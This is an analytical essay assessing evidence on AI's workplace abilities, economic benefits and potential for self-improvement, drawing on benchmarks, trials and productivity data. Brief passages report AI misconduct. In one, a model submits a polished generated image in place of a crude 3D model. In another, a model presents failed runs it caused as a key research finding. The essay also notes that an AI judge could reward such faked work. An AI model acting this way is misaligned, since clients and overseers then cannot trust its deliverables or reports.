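Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, avoided many of these problems by buying work that freelancers had already done. They collected 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. The researchers keep 230 projects private to prevent leaks.

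An agent gets the brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. Across the agents tested, about 18% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, including eight-second videos for clients who wanted eight minutes. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* called the result a reality check and said that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work.

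That was accurate roughly until newer models came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

Part of the early rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better equipment, so the models improved by less than those scores imply. For the July round, the testers gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticize the work before delivery. But a firm using these models for work would provide such equipment too, and the October 2025 scores may have understated what the models tested then could do.

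The table of results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also allows a direct comparison between ordinary benchmarks and the freelance projects.

| Model | Computer use (OSWorld 2.1) | Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 65.6% | 17.9% |
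| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 57.2% | 20.8% |

Every model does far worse on the projects than on the other two tests, as the skeptics would expect. But Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, even though their computer-use scores are only two points apart. In this case the computer-use benchmark understated how much AI had improved at paid work, whereas skeptics usually complain that benchmarks overstate it.

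The 41.3% score could be misread in either direction. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, so even a perfect score would not cover tutoring or project management. But human parity is well below 100%. A second freelancer exactly as good as the first would match or beat the first one's work at least half the time, but not always. Paying other professionals to redo the projects would show what score counts as human parity.

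The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge that opens and inspects the files. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed far too much work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 8.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, which agents are still weak at. A developer who used this judge's verdicts as a training reward would also be rewarding models for faked work.

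### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. In October 2026 Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back on every one of those tasks.

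In one case, GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgment when running a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported the next round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

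The finding that no model passed any task understates what the models can do. Before the October report, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones models can't do. A pass mark of 100% also hides changes in scores below it. Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the two rounds while OpenAI's didn't change, so if the rounds are comparable, some models are getting closer to the pass mark and others aren't.

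### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) wanted a score that would be meaningful outside the test, so they measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person to do. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then had models attempt the same tasks.

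A model nearly always succeeds at tasks that take a person a minute and fails more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results. In one simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply the curve falls and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example that METR's David Rein explains in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode. The number says nothing about how long the model itself takes, which may be minutes.

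A 50% success rate is a low standard for work. If *β* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks of up to about half an hour. Actual slopes vary, but the horizon for reliable work is always much shorter than the 50% horizon.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 110 days. At 210 days the horizon grows a little over threefold in a year, and at 110 days it grows tenfold. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour on the original set in March 2025.

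Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, so they did little to distinguish the best models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking the 12 hours literally, but she took it as a sign that her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours was close to that forecast, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

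Critics care more about which tasks METR chose. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and that people share the chart as if it showed AI replacing knowledge workers in general. The Remote Labor Index supports this objection. When the Center for AI Safety sorted its projects by how long they had taken professionals, the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which professionals do quickly, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Time horizons therefore describe software and similar work, and the "27 hours" figure does not apply to architecture or animation.

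METR's November update also included tasks that are hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization, and that they are improving on the hard-to-score tasks but are still well behind people there. In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

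### What would show that the gap has closed

Skeptics are right that test scores overstate what AI can do at work, but they are wrong to treat the gap as fixed. On projects that people graded by hand, AI's score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, faster than most benchmark users would have predicted. Anyone who still quotes the 2025 figure is making the error they accuse others of, because that number doesn't describe the work AI can do.

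To show that the gap has closed, models would need to do the freelance projects as well as a second professional would, not just score higher on today's benchmarks. They would also need to do as well on new projects of the kinds the index leaves out, where the client changes their mind or the work depends on colleagues. Models that tie on benchmarks should also tie on jobs, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tie only on benchmarks. The clearest sign would be employers handing over whole categories of work and no longer checking the results, as Epoch has begun to do with its simplest charts.

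If the gap persists on open-ended tasks, the time spent checking the model's work will matter most. Suppose a job takes a person *h* hours, checking a model's attempt takes *c* hours, and the person does the job from scratch if the attempt fails. Trying the model first then saves time on average if its chance of success is greater than *c*/*h*, ignoring the model's own cost and any errors the checker misses. At a success rate of 41%, checking must take less than 41% of the time the job would take. A logo easily meets that condition, but a legal brief may not if the lawyer has to read every case it cites, and a research plan may be almost as hard to judge as to write.

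In that world, people would still decide what to do and judge whether it was done well, while models did more and more of the work in between. It would also support Marcus's narrower forecast that these systems will stay unreliable where nothing checks their work. But it would not limit how good models could get at programming, mathematics or breaking into computer systems, where a machine can check at once whether an attempt has worked.

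## The argument that the economic benefits will be small or slow

Some benefit skeptics accept that AI is already very capable but doubt that it will soon make people much richer. Some of them argue that the benefits will be slow because companies and public services take years to learn how to use a new technology. Others argue that the benefits will be small because AI helps with only some of the work in an economy and saves only part of the cost of that work. The two arguments need different evidence. Electricity's economic benefits were slow to arrive but huge, so a delay doesn't show that the eventual gain will be small.

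### Why useful technology spreads slowly

The best-known argument about timing is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay distinguishes invention, the development of new methods such as language models, from innovation, the development of products that people can use, such as a code editor with a model inside it. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and finally they have to change their procedures, staffing, laws and customs to suit them. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, calls this last step diffusion. A laboratory can speed up only invention, because the later steps depend on how fast people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades, even if models improve quickly.

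Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which present the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, list what limits the speed of each stage. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell. Users need time to learn, and regulators want proof of safety wherever a mistake could kill someone. Slow adoption also slows innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn from use. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades.

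His main historical comparison is the factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor, left everything else alone and gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a guide to a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, dates the first central power station to 1881 and the payoff to the 1920s. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was then about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade, and about half of that increase was associated with the new motors.

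Computers raised productivity faster than steam had, according to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), and AI is spreading faster than computers did. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares the technologies by years since launch. It reports that 39 to 45% of American adults were using generative AI at home five or six years after its launch. Home internet access reached that level in five years, the personal computer in 22 and electricity in 26.

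Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these figures count anyone who uses AI at all, however little. According to the World Bank slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

A stronger objection is that AI may be able to remove the obstacles itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that very capable systems could adapt to each organization, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. This is plausible for a firm whose main obstacle is old software or untrained staff, but much less so where the obstacle is a legal duty or a clinical trial that has to follow patients for years. AI may therefore transform software companies long before it transforms hospitals.

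Narayanan has also narrowed the thesis. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that it would hold even if AI began to improve its own abilities, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. In a July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said that the thesis was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception matters because recursive self-improvement may be starting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already speeding up AI research at the company.

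The thesis is also harder to test than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core, that a long causal chain links ability to social effect, "a very weak claim". Almost anyone could accept it and still expect the chain to take only five years. The testable part is the forecast that it will take decades, which rests mostly on the comparison with earlier technologies.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, made the best-known argument that the benefits will be small. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which he circulated in 2024 and published in a journal the next year, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. It rises when people find better ways of working, but buying more machines does not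 by itself raise it.

He relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. Suppose a task accounts for 10% of an economy's costs and a new tool makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. For AI as a whole:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took the share of tasks from two earlier studies. One implied that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks, and the other implied that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying these figures gives 4.6% of all tasks. He based the saving on two experiments, in which ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40% and an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service agents by 14%. He averaged these results and assumed a saving of 27% in labor costs. Labor makes up about 53.5%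 of total costs, so total costs fall by 14.4%. The productivity gain is then 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over the decade, which is less than 0.07% a year.

He thought even this was probably too high. The experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. Allowing for that reduced the estimate to 0.53%.

Because the formula only multiplies, doubling any input doubles the answer.

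| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% |
| Labor saving of 14%, as in customer service | 0.34% |
| Labor saving of 40%, as in the writing experiment | 0.98% |
| AI can affect 40% of tasks instead of 19.9% | 1.3% |
| Firms automate half of the affected tasks instead of 23% | 1.4% |
| Firms automate all of them | 2.9% |
| AI can affect 40% of tasks, firms automate half of those and save 50% of the labor | 5.4% |

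The assumptions in the last row are far more optimistic than Acemoglu's, yet they add only about half a percentage point a year. Adding 1.5 points a year would require a total gain of about 16% over the decade. To reach that, firms would have to use AI for about 60% of all work, even if it halved labor costs wherever they used it. The theorem is exact only for small changes, so these larger results are rough. But they show that anyone who forecasts explosive economic growth must expect AI to take over most work, or expect gains that the formula leaves out.

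Three of the inputs are now out of date. The 19.9% estimate dates from 2023, when people mostly used language models by typing questions into them. Agents now complete a good share of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The 23% figure was a poor guide from the start, because it came from a study of computer vision, which covers tasks such as checking products by camera. It also depended on what AI cost at the time, and costs have fallen steeply. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites research estimating that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. The experiments behind the 27% saving tested chatbots and assistants that gave people suggestions, whereas an agent can do the whole task.

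Labor's share of costs has barely changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labor's share of output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Acemoglu's figure but the lowest since the series began in 1947.

The estimate of 0.66% is therefore probably too low for the decade he was forecasting. How much too low depends on what firms do, because the formula counts only the tasks they hand over to AI and the savings left after people check the work.

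It also leaves out some possible gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that automating more tasks is only one of four channels in Acemoglu's model. Another is that AI may make people more productive at the tasks they keep. Acemoglu also doubted that AI would transform science within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that doubt harder to defend. But a proof doesn't by itself make anything cheaper, and a new drug would still need years of trials.

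### What trials have found

Acemoglu's formula requires an estimate of the average saving from AI, and in one experiment METR measured a negative saving. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they believed it had made them 20% faster. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

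The trial covered a few experts working on familiar code with models from early 2025, so it does not show that AI slows programmers in general. Its more lasting finding is that people can be badly wrong about whether a tool saves them time, which is a reason to distrust surveys that rely on their own estimates.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, which covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools*, a blog post that summarizes the results. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned that these numbers were unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without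 AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. If those were the people and tasks that AI helps most, the trial understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not accurately time people who ran several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, but it does suggest that a trial's result goes out of date within months, at least for a task whose outcome a computer can measure.

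Even when programmers write code much faster, their firms may not produce much more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 companies and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised output. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer on each code change, left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

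Such a bottleneck limits how much time AI can save. If coding takes up a share *s* of the work and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole job takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the time it used to. If coding is 40% of the work and AI doubles its speed, the job still takes 80% as long. If coding became instantaneous, the job would take 60% as long, or longer if review slowed down. Factory owners had the same problem when they replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the belts. A software firm can redesign its review process, but that takes time and is part of diffusion.

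One of the clearest benefits is in medicine. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally examine every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, most scans went to one radiologist and only the riskiest went to two. In the full results, published in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026), screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

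Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can save experts a great deal of time without making screening worse, and it may make screening better.

The same trial also supports the argument about timing. It began in 2021 and its full results appeared in 2026, so the tool was five years old before health services learned whether they could rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that medical AI often needs another three to five years of approvals, integration and training after it matches human experts in research settings. AI has also not replaced radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people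 should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, which now uses more than 250 AI models, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, according to Prospect.

### Firms and national statistics

Most firms had seen little return from AI by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds used it themselves, but for only about an hour and a half a week on average. They predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about twice what Acemoglu predicted for ten years. But they were probably thinking of output per worker, which also rises when firms buy equipment, so the two predictions may not be comparable. Such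 estimates can also be wrong, as those of METR's programmers were.

Data on pay and hours are consistent with what the executives reported. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark two years after adoption, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. But averages can hide losses for particular groups. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work.

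American labor productivity, or output per hour, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the whole year it rose 2.4%, only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.3% since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, and that generative AI's effect so far seems small. Most of their analysis dates from June, before the strong third quarter. They also think AI will likely have large and lasting effects eventually.

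The national figures can't yet show how large those effects will be. The Bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%, so the revision alone was almost twenty times the gain Acemoglu predicted for a year. Even the half point a year in the last row of the table would be hard to detect over such a short period. The data therefore supports neither the people who cite flat statistics as proof that AI does nothing nor those who credit AI with one good quarter.

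Productivity gains are easier to see in the industries that use AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) looks at publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker in this sector rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy and the sector's average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector produces roughly a twentieth of American output, so growing six points faster than its average would add about 0.3 points to national growth. Some of the rise may come from new data centers, which raise output per worker even if workers are no more efficient. Payrolls have also been shrinking in the AI-heavy industries where output per worker is rising fastest, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026).

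Many economists expected a delay before AI raised productivity. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that the same is happening with AI. A firm that adopts a new technology spends money on retraining, new procedures and failed experiments. The statistics count this spending as a cost but miss most of the lasting value it creates, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. This explanation fits the evidence, but it would fit a useless technology equally well until the rise was due, so anyone who relies on it should say when they expect productivity to rise.

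### Users, revenue and the bubble

People have taken up AI much faster than firms have profited from it. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). But its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Fortune in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). That is about $42 a year per weekly user. In the third quarter, the company reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026).

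Two flat months are weak evidence that demand has peaked, especially since revenue for the quarter was almost three times what it was a year earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The losses are the more serious problem, because investors have committed money on the assumption that profits will follow. By late October 2026, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly for AI, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026).

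Much of the money invested in AI is borrowed. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales then depend partly on its own investment, and trouble at one firm can spread quickly to the other. The Bank also warned that share prices looked stretched and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

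A technology's value to its users is different from what its owners can earn from it. Skeptics often confuse the two when they treat signs of a bubble as evidence that AI is useless, and enthusiasts do the same when they treat the number of users as evidence that there is no bubble. Suppose companies spend $100 billion on data centers, and customers would be willing to pay $180 billion for the services. If competition pushes prices down until customers pay only $70 billion, investors lose $30 billion but customers gain $110 billion, so society as a whole is $80 billion better off. The low prices behind LeCun's warning of a bubble also make AI a good deal for its users.

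The same thing happened with British railways in the 1840s, when investors lost fortunes but the railways stayed in use. Bajarin (2025), replying in *AI Is Our Electricity Moment* to people who call the AI build-out a bubble, points out that electricity also had speculative booms, in the 1880s and the late 1920s. His point shows that a bubble wouldn't make AI useless, but shareholders could still lose money. A crash can also hurt people who never invested, if banks stop lending or employers cut jobs, and those losses would have to be subtracted from the $80 billion.

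An AI crash might also leave less behind than a railway crash, because tracks last for decades and AI chips become outdated within a few years, although the buildings, power lines and research would survive. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the benefits will come slowly, the danger to investors is greater. Much of the debt will fall due, and most of the chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete, before a hospital that starts testing a new AI system today decides whether to use it.

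## The argument that AI will not rapidly improve itself

Narayanan expects AI to change society slowly unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Many skeptics doubt that AI will improve itself dramatically. They accept that AI helps programmers write the code for new AI, but they expect this help to run into limits long before it leads to superintelligence. Most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years assume that such limits won't prevent it.

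### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out that the process can repeat, which Good left implicit. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

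Later writers specified a timescale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "fast takeoff" as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of weeks or less (both quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*).

Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises alone. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a second that is 10% better, and the second takes two years to design a third that is 5% better still. Each has designed a better machine, but progress is slowing down. The argument also needs the premise that each improvement speeds up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining discoveries slows it down.

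### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks that premise in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He rejects the hypothesis that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained that some defenders had retreated to a "weak" version without the acceleration, which he considers a different claim. He does not rely on the common objection that "intelligence" is too vague to measure. As the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out, anyone can restate the argument with a bundle of test scores in place of intelligence, and it would be just as worrying.

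Thorstad's first objection is that good ideas get harder to find. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, smarter machines may need their extra ability just to keep up the old pace of progress.

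He also expects bottlenecks. When most parts of research speed up, the whole process has to wait for the rest. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for a training run to finish or for a factory to make more chips.

Physical limits are a third obstacle, since transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and chips need power and cooling. These limits rule out endless growth, but they don't mean growth will stop near the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a server full of AI chips uses, so physics allows much more efficient thinking than today's machines achieve.

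Finally, Thorstad doubts that more computing power brings proportionally more intelligence. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose at a roughly constant rate. But how fast performance appears to rise depends partly on the units. In chess, each 400 points of rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The relevant quantity for an intelligence explosion is how much research the AI can do, which neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure.

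### How much each doubling buys

Thorstad's first objection shows that returns to research diminish. Whether that prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly they diminish, which a simple model can express.

Suppose that each doubling of total research effort, counted from the beginning of the field, yields *r* doublings of AI ability. Ability here means the amount of research the AI does per month on a fixed stock of computers. To double its ability, the AI must then multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, but the AI now works twice as fast. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

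2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.3, this is about 0.85, so a doubling that took 12 months is followed by one that takes about 10, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, it is about 1.35, so the next doubling takes about 16 months and progress slows down. At exactly 1 the pace stays the same.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
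|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 5 | 0.57 | 2.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. In the model, this takes years even when progress accelerates, unless the first doubling is already very fast. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described it happening in days or weeks.

The chip industry shows why diminishing returns don't rule out rapid self-improvement. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If a chip could have done the research itself, with returns like these, explosive improvement would have followed even though ideas were getting much harder to find. The chip data, Thorstad's best-known evidence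 for his first objection, are therefore compatible with the hypothesis he rejects.

But transistor counts don't measure AI ability, and nobody has measured *r* for AI well. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, estimated it at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the figures in the table fall within that range, so the model can't yet predict whether AI will rapidly improve itself.

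### When computing power is scarce

The model also assumes that AI can do research without any extra computing power for experiments. In practice, researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Suppose research effort is the square root of labor times the square root of computing power, so that the two matter equally. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling the AI's labor raises research effort by only about 41%. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if *r* is greater than 2. At *r* = 1.3, where progress sped up under the original assumption, each doubling now takes about 20% longer than the last.

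This is Thorstad's second objection in mathematical form, and it is stronger than the first. Better algorithms partly answer it, because they let researchers train a model of a given ability on fewer chips. But experiments on the largest models still need a great many chips, and some results appear only at that size.

In a stricter bottleneck, nothing can substitute for the slow part of the work, so that part limits the gain from speeding up the rest, as code review does in software firms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how AI might escape this limit. Greater efficiency provides more AI labor for tasks AI can already do, while greater capability lets AI take over more of the remaining tasks. Tasks that only people can do eventually limit the gains from efficiency alone, so an intelligence explosion also requires AI to keep learning new kinds of research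 work.

Luuk simulated a researcher who searches for discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent researcher chooses better hypotheses but can't make a test run faster. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even a researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Luuk concludes that experiments set a minimum time for discoveries. Part of this result follows from the simulation's design, because its researchers can't invent a quicker test. Luuk also concedes that the limit applies much less to purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital, although a large training run can take months.

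### METR's findings at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

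The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

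METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, Thorstad's bottlenecks exist but are not yet holding Anthropic back.

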